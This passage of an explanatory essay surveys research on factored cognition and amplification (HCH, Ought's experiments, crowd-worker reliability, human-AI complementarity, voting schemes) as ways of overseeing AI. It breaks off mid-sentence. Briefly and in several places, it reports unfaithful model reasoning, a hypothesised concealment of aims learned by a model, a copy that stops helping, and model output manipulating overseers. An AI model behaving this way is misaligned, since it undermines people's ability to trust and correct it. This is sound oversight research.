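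The most direct challenge comes from *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Daniela Retelny and colleagues, who followed 22 workers in six online teams. Each team had a complex web development project and a workflow that laid out the tasks in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something new from the work. Retelny and colleagues concluded that fixed workflows might remain unable to handle complex work.

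In HCH, a worker chooses each subquestion after reading the answers to the earlier ones, so the plan can change as the work goes on. But each worker can change only their own part of it. Suppose the worker pricing tunnels for a city's new transit system discovers that moving one station by a street would avoid the most expensive tunnel. Station locations belong to a different branch, where workers are comparing how well each design serves passengers. The discovery is useful only if the worker mentions it without being asked and everyone above them passes it on.

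### When the pieces depend on each other

Engineers call this difficulty a leaky abstraction. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets one person use another's work without knowing how it was done, and it leaks when the hidden details turn out to matter. One critic of factored cognition described designing hardware in teams of about ten. A problem with a laser was sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear when someone realised that the customer's real requirements were slightly different. The team members constantly explained things to each other and ended up with largely overlapping knowledge. The critic thought that ten such people could design something better than any one of them could, but that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would wreck the project.

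The obvious reply is that workers can explain more. Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, pointed out that detailed, time-consuming communication isn't necessarily a problem for a scheme with unlimited free labour. Workers can ask follow-up questions and pass along pointers to material they may need later. But the tunnel worker can't sensibly suggest moving a station without knowing what the tunnel is for. If every subquestion comes with its purpose and the purpose of the question above it, workers are more likely to notice such things, but the subquestion is less self-contained and takes longer to read. With enough added context, every worker is back to learning the whole project.

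Wentworth made a similar point about a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows how to write one. He expected one person with both kinds of knowledge to write a better contract than the pair could, even with plenty of goodwill on both sides. A defender of HCH answered that an enormous team of copies of the owner, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ of them, might still match that person. It is hard to say what such a team would produce, but the defender's reply makes clear that the team only has to write as good a contract as that person would, not think in the same way.

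### Insight that takes years

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) retells a story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for results that seemed to come from nowhere. He was given a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered in order from 1 to *n*. The house numbers below *x* add up to the same total as those above it, and the task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested inside it, that solved this puzzle and every other of its kind. He explained that he had known the answer must be a continued fraction and had asked himself which one.

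A tree could solve the puzzle easily. The two totals are equal when

> x² = n(n + 1)/2.

One worker derives this, and 451 others each take one value of *n* from 50 to 500 and check whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. Only *n* = 288 works, and it gives *x* = 204.

The general solution comes from rearranging the equation as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, which shows that (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to the square root of 2. The square root of 2 has the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting this off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on, and every second fraction from 3/2 onwards is a solution. For example, 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with *x* = 6, and 577/408 gives the street of 288. Each step is easy to check once someone has written it down, but none of the 451 workers has any reason to think of a continued fraction.

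Zhu accepted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, as later mathematicians did for most of them, but saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. If it can't, HCH is probably not universal in Christiano's sense, because an AI that proved theorems as Ramanujan did would know things that the tree overseeing it did not.

One commenter replied that the tree could study such an AI, work out why its methods succeed and then reason in the same way. The commenter doubted that this would be quick, because analysing an opaque program might require new theory and far more resources than running it. In a more modest version of the scheme, the tree would reject any computation that it couldn't understand within a fixed resource limit. That might be safer, but it would discard the results that made a Ramanujan useful.

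Another commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that Ramanujan's thinking was not completely different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's Fields medallists should be able to imitate him. This argument applies only if the workers are Fields medallists, who bring decades of training to their fifteen minutes. It leaves open whether ordinary workers could build up that kind of insight together.

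Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed that point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined clever workers who each work for a single day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the huge table of numbers that describes it. Someone who knows no calculus can get a feel for a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose this method because he knew of no everyday picture that would let such a person use it in a design, let alone invent it. The workers could follow rules they didn't understand, as in the Turing machine construction, but then the understanding would not be theirs.

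Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than one person thinking for as long as they like. He expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He also believed the method could handle tasks that seemed harder to him than Yudkowsky's example.

The relay suggests how short-lived workers might accumulate knowledge. One reader of the results compared the players to alchemists in a story who spend their first years catching up with their predecessors, and who make progress only because other people keep condensing what is known. The reader suggested that every few turns a player should only organise the notes. Some of the relay groups had thought of this themselves. Scientists similarly condense knowledge into textbooks, but a student still spends months on a calculus textbook. Yudkowsky's workers would need one they could absorb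 in a day with enough time left to use it.

### The piece that will not split

Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he was much more optimistic about splitting mathematics than about splitting any problem that involves the real world. But he argued that an alignment plan that relies on splitting every problem, and then every subproblem, fails if there is even one piece that people can't split without losing some crucial consideration.

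Suppose the plan requires splitting 100 subproblems, and each has a 99% chance of being splittable, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 can be split is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 subproblems, it is close to zero.

However, the calculation assumes that there is only one way to divide the problem, and there are usually several. A worker who gets nowhere with one set of subquestions can report this, and the worker above can try another set. The plan fails only if every way of dividing the problem leaves a piece that can't be split. If workers notice that they are stuck, they return no answer, which probably does no great harm. It is more dangerous when, as Wentworth described, the split looks fine but leaves out the crucial consideration.

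Another response to the argument is to let a team spend longer on a piece that is hard to split. The definition of HCH doesn't require a 15-minute limit or a single person, and one commenter suggested making each worker a small team that included the scheme's best-known critics. A team with a month could keep track of many interdependent details. But each month of its work would give a model only one example to learn from, and short tasks were chosen because they produce many examples.

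Perhaps the strongest reply is that the plan doesn't need to split every problem. One defender explained that, for alignment, the only question that has to be split is how good an AI's proposed action is. A model could have an insight all at once, as Ramanujan did, and the tree would only have to check the result. This was also part of why Ought turned to evaluation. Splitting only the evaluation makes the hypothesis more plausible for mathematics, where a proof can be checked step by step. It helps less with a research plan or a transit system, where the evaluation may depend on as many connected details as the design did. Even Ought's tree about the meaning of a music review was unfinished after two months.

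### Handing the pieces to models

Ought ended its experiments with human participants at the end of 2019, after a test in which people checked arguments one step at a time. It then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped forecasters form and track their predictions (*Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, 2020) and later became an assistant for reviewing research literature. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, noted that the last results did not seem very conclusive and asked what the change implied for this style of alignment.

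Replacing people with models was partly what Ought had always intended. Its researchers had used people because the models of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning, and they planned to automate the participants' work gradually. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions such as how many cells are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species. A good split asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divides the first by the second. The model matched the human steps only 15% of the time. On a separate set of questions that required several web searches, a system built on the same model got about 30% right. Still, the human experiments stopped before Ought had answered the question they were designed to test.

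Ought had another reason to keep the pieces separate when models did the work. A model can write out plausible reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, argued that if the individual steps don't share the larger context, the written reasoning must be complete and must actually produce the conclusion.

In 2023 Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, a group based mainly at Anthropic, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this isolation in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the ordinary method, called chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In a second method, it wrote subquestions,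 such as how big a Great Dane is, and answered them all in one conversation. In the factored method, it answered each subquestion in a fresh conversation that did not include the original question. It could then use those answers to write further subquestions, until it had enough information to choose an answer.

The researchers also tested how faithful the written reasoning was, meaning how accurately it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably ignoring what it had written. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how far accuracy fell.

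| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after seeing examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions hardly lowered accuracy. Isolating them lowered it by 3.8 points, the closest estimate here of the accuracy lost by making subtasks self-contained. On elementary science questions, the factored method scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% for answering directly. It did worse for reasons Ought's participants would have recognized. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them in much the same form.

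In return, isolation made the model less susceptible to the user's suggestion. The subquestion format alone made it more susceptible, so the benefit seems to have come from hiding the suggestion from the conversations where the model answered the subquestions. The protection was incomplete because the model saw the original question again when it chose its final answer. In a third test, where the correct answer to every example was "A", the methods that used written reasoning were about equally robust to this pattern.

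The increase in changed answers is both good and bad, because a model that relies on its written steps is easier to check but also more likely to be misled by a wrong step. The questions were also an easy test of splitting. Most were short and factual, and the researchers chose two of the four sets because their questions suit step-by-step reasoning or splitting.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training a model specifically to split questions might reduce the loss of accuracy. Their figures come from one model, now several generations old, so the loss may be much larger or smaller today.

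## The workers: what crowd work shows about small human judgements

Even when a question splits well, people still have to answer the pieces. An obvious objection is that the combined judgement can be no better than the workers' attention, knowledge, incentives and biases allow. Nobody has ever run a tree of a million workers, but researchers have paid strangers online for small judgements since the 2000s and have measured what goes wrong.

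The comparison isn't exact, because a typical crowd worker is an anonymous stranger who earns a few cents per task. The designers choose the person in HCH, and Ought's participants were mostly volunteer programmers and people from AI organisations. Some faults of crowd work come from hiring strangers for low pay and should disappear with better workers. The faults that appear even when everyone is trying matter more for HCH.

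### Inattention, lies and pay

The cognitive scientist Todd Gureckis, in *Mechanical Turk* (2021), gives two very different figures for inattention from his own research. In one study, 300 people read some tedious instructions and had to answer every comprehension question correctly to continue. About 16% needed more than three attempts, and one person needed 22. Gureckis treats 16% as an upper limit for bad data in that study, because some of those people may have struggled with the English. In another study, nearly 40% of participants failed questions about everyday physics that had obvious answers. He couldn't say how many were careless people and how many were bots.

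*Making Better Use of the Crowd* describes an experiment that measured dishonesty among crowd workers. Each of 175 workers rolled a die and reported the result, earning an extra 25 cents for every point. Nobody could check the rolls. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5, but the workers' average was 3.91, and perhaps a third of those who rolled a one or a two lied. In a second version, 232 workers reported 30 rolls each, and the average fell to 3.57. Lying is riskier over 30 rolls because a long run of sixes would look suspicious. A worker who answers one question and leaves is like someone reporting a single roll, so a tree of workers would be safer if it kept a record of each person's answers.

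Even a little lying distorts results when few workers can truthfully say yes. Researchers asked more than 2,000 workers whether they were the parent or guardian of a child with autism. When the question appeared to determine who could join a later study, 7.8% said yes, compared with 4.3% when it did not. The difference suggests that only 3.5% of workers lied, but they would have made up 45% of the people in the later study. Someone using crowd workers to look for rare dangerous actions by an AI would have the same problem, since a few careless false alarms could outnumber the real ones.

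Several experiments found that paying workers more increased the amount of work they did but not its quality. More recent experiments found that higher pay did improve quality on tasks where extra time produces a better answer. It is hard to guess which tasks those are. One team was surprised to find that reading handwriting isn't one of them, because workers could either make out a word or they couldn't. Bonuses for good work also have to be large enough for workers to notice, and a 5-cent bonus on a 50-cent task had no useful effect.

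Workers in a tree often won't know what their work is for, but an experiment with medical images gives some reassurance that this won't make them careless. Workers who believed they were helping cancer research labelled more images than workers who had no explanation, but their labels weren't significantly more accurate. Accuracy suffered only among workers who had learned that the researchers would throw their labels away.

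The threat of not being paid also affects which work people will do. On Mechanical Turk, the requester who posts a task can reject the finished work, pay nothing and still keep it. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, in *Taking a HIT* (2016), analysed 1,092 comments about the site's terms from 391 American workers, and 437 of the comments dealt with rejection. One worker lost pay for entering an "old code" that the survey itself had given at the end. Rejections also lower a worker's approval rate, which disqualifies them from better jobs. Workers protect themselves by avoiding unfamiliar requesters and choosing tasks with clear instructions and standards. But amplification is meant for questions where nobody can state the standard in advance. A worker who does accept such a question has a reason to give whatever answer the requester seems to expect.

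A chosen and fairly paid worker would have much less reason to rush or lie. The next group of faults doesn't depend on motives.

### Biases in honest answers

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested how the design of a task can distort people's answers. Workers judged whether documents were relevant to search topics, and Eickhoff compared their judgements with those of experts at NIST, the US standards institute. In each of five versions of the task, three workers judged each of 4,500 pairs of topics and documents. Workers earned 3 cents per judgement.

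| What workers saw | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| The document's title and text | 79% |
| Three documents to rank, one a weaker version of another | 71% |
| The document plus some extra details, about half marked "unknown" | 70% |
| The document plus the real votes of earlier workers | 69% |
| Irrelevant details first, then the document | 63% |

The last row is an example of anchoring, which means giving too much weight to whatever came first. In a smaller test, Eickhoff first showed workers only a document's age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index", then asked them to judge its relevance. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose to 67% after they read the document and could change their answers, but workers who had seen everything at once reached 81%. When Eickhoff showed the document first, the meaningless numbers did no harm.

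Workers in a tree receive information in stages too. Someone who reads a confident but poorly supported answer from a worker below them may hold on to it after better evidence arrives. If workers can see what others concluded, early mistakes may also spread, as they did when Eickhoff displayed earlier votes.

He also trained search engines on the workers' judgements. On news articles, one system scored 0.32 on a standard measure of ranking quality when trained on judgements from the plain version of the task. When trained on the biased judgements from the anchored version, it scored 0.21, below the 0.25 scored by a much older formula that needs no training.

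Eickhoff designed the four distorting versions to provoke these biases, so his results don't show how large the biases usually are. But similar effects occur in ordinary work. White and Craswell report in *The crowd is made of people* that the labels Microsoft buys for its search engine, Bing, vary with the time of day, with fatigue and with which result appears on the left.

In a 2021 study, *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues asked 109 workers to rate the viewpoints of 643 search results about zoos or social networks, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. Agreement between the workers was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings tended to follow their own opinions and the first rating they had given.

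The researchers then made several changes at once. They hired only workers with a strong record and kept only search results that took a clear side. Agreement rose to 0.79, and they found no further sign of either bias, but nobody can say which change helped most. The researchers suspected that ambiguous items had been the main problem. Someone building a dataset can reasonably leave those out, but someone overseeing an AI can't, because the ambiguous cases are the ones that need judgement.

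Draws and colleagues also offer requesters a checklist of 12 questions, adapted from one for business decisions. The questions include whether workers can see other people's evaluations and whether they might overestimate their own ability. Requesters seem to need the checklist, since only 8 of the 27 recent crowdsourcing papers the team examined discussed the influence of such biases even in part.

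These results are more worrying for HCH than the evidence about lying. Eickhoff saw no reason why people in a laboratory would be immune, although he hadn't tested any. A careful expert can also anchor on a first impression, and if every worker is a copy of the same expert, the copies will tend to anchor in the same direction. On the other hand, Eickhoff lowered accuracy by up to 16 points by changing only the presentation of the task, which the people who design the tree control.

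### Whose judgement it is

Crowd workers also differ from the public, and the mix of workers changes with the hour. In November 2016, 70–80% of Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States and 10–20% in India, though these shares shifted widely over the day. Even among Americans, people who worked at night were more likely to be single than those who worked in the morning.

This hardly matters if the question is whether a picture contains a bus. But when the task is to compare two transit systems, a worker in the tree may have to decide how much weight to give people who aren't born yet, and the answer could depend on who was online that afternoon. HCH avoids this by using one person throughout, which makes the answers consistent but gives every worker in the tree that person's values and gaps in knowledge.

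### Workers who ask a chatbot

Since late 2022, workers have also been able to hand their tasks to a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarising task had done so.

A month later, the same researchers and several others ran the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic studies. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers there used a language model. The researchers then tested ways to prevent this with 720 workers in nine groups. Estimated use was 28% with no restrictions, but 16% when they told workers directly not to use a chatbot and displayed the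 text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Politely asking workers to use their own words made almost no difference. Of the 31 workers whom the strictest tests caught using a chatbot, only 11 admitted it.

The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were much more like one another. Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot seems to have made the remaining human summaries slightly worse.

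Workers may be welcome to use a chatbot when the aim is a good summary. But a worker who is meant to provide an independent human check on a model doesn't provide one by asking a similar model, even though the answer is still recorded as approved by a person.

Later estimates of how many crowd workers use language models range from almost none to more than four-fifths, partly because researchers have counted different things. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people whether they had ever used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions, and 34% said yes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the team surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for signs of chatbot use in a single five-minute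 survey and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

Software that completes a whole survey without a person is a separate problem and seems much rarer. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms that detected such agents in at most 1% of cases outside Mechanical Turk, though his company has an interest in that result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports 16% for Mechanical Turk, but adds that many of those answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts. In a test by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check that stopped 83% of AI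 agents.

By October 2026, the situation in online research looked mostly less alarming than it had in 2023. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that such submissions were uncommon but routinely approved, so payment does little to discourage them. The findings also mean that Mechanical Turk, where researchers ran most of the older studies, is now a poor guide to what a well-run group of paid workers can do.

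### Screening, repetition and staged checks

Requesters usually try to keep bad workers out. They can demand a high approval rate and a minimum number of approved tasks, often 5,000. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tested both requirements. In one task, 216 workers read a short document and marked every mention of two people or things. In the other, 224 workers rated how positive ten pieces of text were.

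Approval rates were useful for predicting who would do good work. Among workers with a rate below 99%, fewer than a quarter did well on the document task. In a follow-up limited to people with a rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, 60 of 92 did well. Past experience was a less reliable guide. Workers with more experience tended to do better on the document task, but on the rating task those with a middling amount did worst. The results suggested that a threshold of 2,500 tasks would work about as well as the usual 5,000.

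A third of the screened workers still did poorly on a fairly simple reading task. Screening also burdens workers in a way requesters rarely see. Reaching 5,000 approved tasks takes a worker about two months, mostly on badly paid jobs, and the median wage on the platform was $2.54 an hour.

Many requesters write their own entry tests as well. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who buy data for AI systems and found that they often relied on improvised tests and unexamined ideas about who the workers were. The researchers argue that these tests can harm data quality. A good test also needs questions with known answers. Designers of a tree could find many such questions for workers at the bottom, who look up costs or check sums, but few for the people near the top.

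The second common remedy is to have several people answer the same question and use a program to combine their answers, often giving more weight to workers who have tended to agree with the rest. This corrects random slips, but it did little for the biased judgements in Eickhoff's study, which still matched the experts' only 69% of the time after a majority vote across all four distorting versions.

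Another approach is to have workers check each other in stages. In 2010 Michael Bernstein and colleagues built Soylent, a word processor add-in that sends text to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. It uses a pattern called Find-Fix-Verify. One group of workers marks passages that need attention, and the program keeps those that several people marked. Another group rewrites each passage, and a third votes on the rewrites and removes the bad ones. The stages guard against lazy workers who correct only the easiest mistake and overeager ones who rewrite the whole paragraph.

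Find-Fix-Verify fits easily into a tree of questions, since each stage is a small task that someone can do without knowing the rest. It relies on the last group recognising a bad result, and most readers can tell when a shortened sentence has lost its meaning. But a subtle error in a safety argument could get past all three groups, because the last group might not recognise it. Checks also use up honest workers' patience, so, as Gureckis points out, the ideal check would take cheats and bots a lot of effort and everyone else none.

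### Three pictures of the worker

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that it is misleading to think of HCH as a large Mechanical Turk job. He described three versions of the worker, each giving a different reason to hope the system would be safe.

In the Mechanical Turk version, a hired worker called Bob spends a short time on one question and knows nothing about the rest of the tree. The argument that this is safe is that Bob means well, thinks as humans do, and has to write his questions in ordinary language, so other people can monitor them. On this view, the reasoning of the whole tree should stay close to human reasoning and reflect human values.

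The lookup table version replaces Bob, the human in HCH, with a table. A safety research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, which the team claims cover all human reasoning. For each question, the team lists the subquestions to ask and writes a short program that combines the answers. Safety depends on the team's knowledge, anything it can prove about the system and how the system performs in tests. At 15 minutes per entry, writing the table would take 12,500 people a year of full-time work.

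The overseer's manual is a compromise in which Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions safely, and Bob studies and applies them while the team monitors his work. Saunders compared this to translation: nobody could write a table of every ten-word English sentence and its German equivalent, but people can learn to translate any such sentence. Bob is likewise, in effect, a compressed version of a table too large to write. The case for safety again rests mainly on Alice's team, which has run many experiments with people like Bob and knows roughly how they will respond.

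Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk version left out this design work, and that without it a large tree might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. The crowd work evidence supports him on the value of design. Eickhoff's workers came from the same marketplace whether they scored 79% or 63%. A good manual would tell Bob to read the evidence before anyone else's opinion.

A commenter replied that the two stronger versions lose part of HCH's appeal. Some people had preferred HCH to more formal approaches because the system would learn to reason in ways humans endorse, so researchers would not have to notice and solve every critical problem before building the system. A lookup table brings that requirement back, and so does the manual if Bob mostly follows its rules.

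Saunders agreed "to some extent". The table would need a way to correct every mistake, though the people writing it could add variants of each question and a thousand sanity checks. Someone following a manual could do a little more, such as answering correctly despite a typing error that the table couldn't handle. But a worker who sees only small fragments can't notice much. He thought the problem might be easier than designing a safe reasoner formally, but still "tricky to get right". Another commenter said both versions looked a lot like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Saunders accepted that human-like reasoning was not enough by itself to show that the whole computation would be safe.

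The choice of version therefore changes the source of the errors but doesn't eliminate them. When Bob is free to use his own judgement, he makes ordinary human mistakes. The more closely he has to follow the manual, the more those are replaced by any mistakes in the manual, which every worker in the tree repeats.

### What Christiano expects from contractors

A critic of the proposal suggested that the people answering questions might have aims of their own. A worker might, for example, want to use the system to do some good in the world, but give dull, direct answers to avoid being removed from the project. A model trained on those answers could also learn the concealment.

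Christiano didn't think this was a major issue. He pointed out that the "human" in his proposals is a process that includes contractors, the people who train the model, and their discussions about unclear cases and disagreements. Contractors will sometimes be sloppy if nobody monitors them. He took systematic errors more seriously than random ones. When contractors consistently do something different from what the developers want, he said, their answers could easily be "worse than random". But he thought developers could watch for such errors, and that they were very different from a system that works against its users.

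He also expected less of the workers than critics often assume. He thought they didn't have to be especially wise or creative, because they were only helping to build a process that responds properly to evidence. He worried more that a model's highly optimised output might manipulate the people who read it.

This kind of monitoring can deal with most faults caused by pay and inattention. It is less certain to catch a bias that the monitors share, as they might if they wrote the instructions. The critic, still unconvinced, made the related point that developers want to teach a model one thing but actually give it the output of people trying to convey that thing, with whatever patterns those people add.

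### What people add when the model is better

Models now outperform ordinary raters on many tasks, so a tree of human workers could be less accurate than a single model. Two studies from 2026 each recruited raters on Prolific and tested for complementarity, meaning that people and a model do better together than either does alone.

| | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Shi and colleagues |
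|---|---|---|
| Questions collected | 1,886 | 3,957 |
| Model alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Majority of raters, without help | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Raters right and model wrong | 8.9% of questions | 12.7% of questions |
| Effect of choosing between them | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The first study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the accuracy figures come from 952 test questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Shi and colleagues' model figures are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70%, which helps explain why their raters came so close to it.

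In both studies, people correctly answered a fair number of the questions that the model got wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, an imaginary judge who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Mistakes were also less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), so a second model isn't a full substitute for a human rater. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, people were good at spotting signs of everyday fraud and social manipulation, while the model was better at finding technical threats.

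Neither team could take much advantage of this. The usual method, called routing, is to accept the model's answer when its confidence is high and the raters' answer when it is low. But models are often wrong with high confidence. On the deception questions in the first study, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at indicating which of its answers were right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best routing rule for each, the result was on average slightly worse than using only the source that was better overall.

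Both teams also tried to help the raters directly. In the first study, raters got this help only on the 191 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the test portion rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain was on questions the model had answered correctly, and the improvement on the rest was small enough to be due to chance.

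Shi and colleagues tried to make raters less deferential by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding how confident the model was, but this didn't work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On a set of questions about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was correct, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time.

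Splitting the questions had mixed results. GPT-5-mini divided each of the 191 questions into about nine subtasks, answered the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest, about a fifth, to people. Accuracy was higher than that of unaided raters by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on a very hard general exam and 10 on factual searches, but 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. These differences are based on very few questions, with only about 15 from GPQA Diamond. People handled just 0.5% of the subtasks for the long texts, so nearly all of the largest gain probably came from the model.

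Splitting made no difference on the three sets of deception questions, where raters had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. This was because the model split up the subject of the conversation and left out the purpose of the task. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and no rater was asked about deception. In their version, Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each subtask related to the overall objective. Raters still became slightly worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 84.9%.

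These results are tentative. The first study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one it reported. The second did not assign raters to conditions in a way that could prove the help caused the change. All the raters were members of the public, and experts might catch different errors. In both studies a model split up the task, whereas in HCH the person does that.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. They point to earlier work in which raters relied on a model more sensibly when they saw its evidence but not its conclusion. Their suggestion would be awkward to combine with iterated amplification, where the person at the top works mainly from answers the model has already given.

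## Combining the answers

A worker near the top of a tree mostly reads other workers' answers and draws a conclusion from them. Even a worker who reasons perfectly can reach a wrong conclusion if one of those answers is wrong, and a large tree contains many answers that could be wrong.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 64 steps, all of which must be right, and each worker gets a step right 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 64 steps are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. Now give each step to three workers and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

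> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of getting all 64 steps right rises to about 98%.

That improvement depends on the workers making different mistakes. Suppose half of each worker's errors come from something all three share, such as a misleading phrase in the question. All three are then wrong on 0.5% of steps, and voting can't correct those errors. The chance of success falls to about 72%, and a thousand workers per step would raise it only to 73%.

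The difference grows with the size of the tree. The table adds two tree sizes described earlier, with three subquestions per worker and four or six levels below the top.

| Steps that must all be right | One worker per step | Three workers, independent errors | Three workers, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | 98% | 72% |
| 121 | 30% | 96% | 54% |
| 1,093 | 0.002% | 72% | 0.4% |

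An error in one part matters less for many real questions. A wrong cost estimate for one station probably won't change which of two transit designs is judged better. But a single wrong step can invalidate a proof or break a computer program.

### Voting when there is no single right answer

Christiano described in 2016 how splitting a task among copies of a model makes the group more capable but less reliable. If one bad answer spoils the result, ten copies that each fail 1% of the time will together fail almost 10% of the time. If developers then train a new model to match that group, including its flaws, ten copies of the new model will together fail 63% of the time.

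Christiano's remedy was to alternate splitting with a second procedure, reliability amplification. Three copies of the model discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Christiano was less concerned about slips than about a copy that had stopped trying to help.

If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, there will be exactly one bad copy in the group about 3% of the time. The result then depends on how well the two good copies can recognise a good proposal:

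- If they can't, the group picks the bad proposal a third of the time, and its failure rate is still about 1%.
- If the bad proposal wins one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.3%, and a 64-step task succeeds 81% of the time.
- If they always can, the failure rate is 0.03%, the same as for a simple majority vote.

A program can't just count matching answers, because two good transit plans will never be identical. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. Unless the copies with good answers can agree on one, no vote will reduce the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks are harder still, because the copy that proposed the winning first move may be the only one that knows what it planned to do next. Arguing also takes time that the copies could have used to work on the problem, and a bad copy that is much cleverer than the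 others may lead them into mistakes they can't foresee.

Voting therefore gives up some capability to gain reliability, while splitting does the opposite. The scheme works only if alternating the two improves both capability and reliability. Christiano thought this was plausible but far from certain, and accepted that cascading failures could otherwise make the approach unworkable.

One commenter noticed that the scheme assumes failure is rare on every question. If workers get a question right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three workers is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2% of the time. Individual accuracy can be this low when the design of a task pushes most workers towards the same wrong answer.

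### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far splitting and voting could go, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a pile of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models that tried to write out the whole solution did well only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

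The researchers made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each request contained the rules, the previous move and the current position, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The program repeated the request until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong reply competes with the right one, a required lead of *k* votes gives

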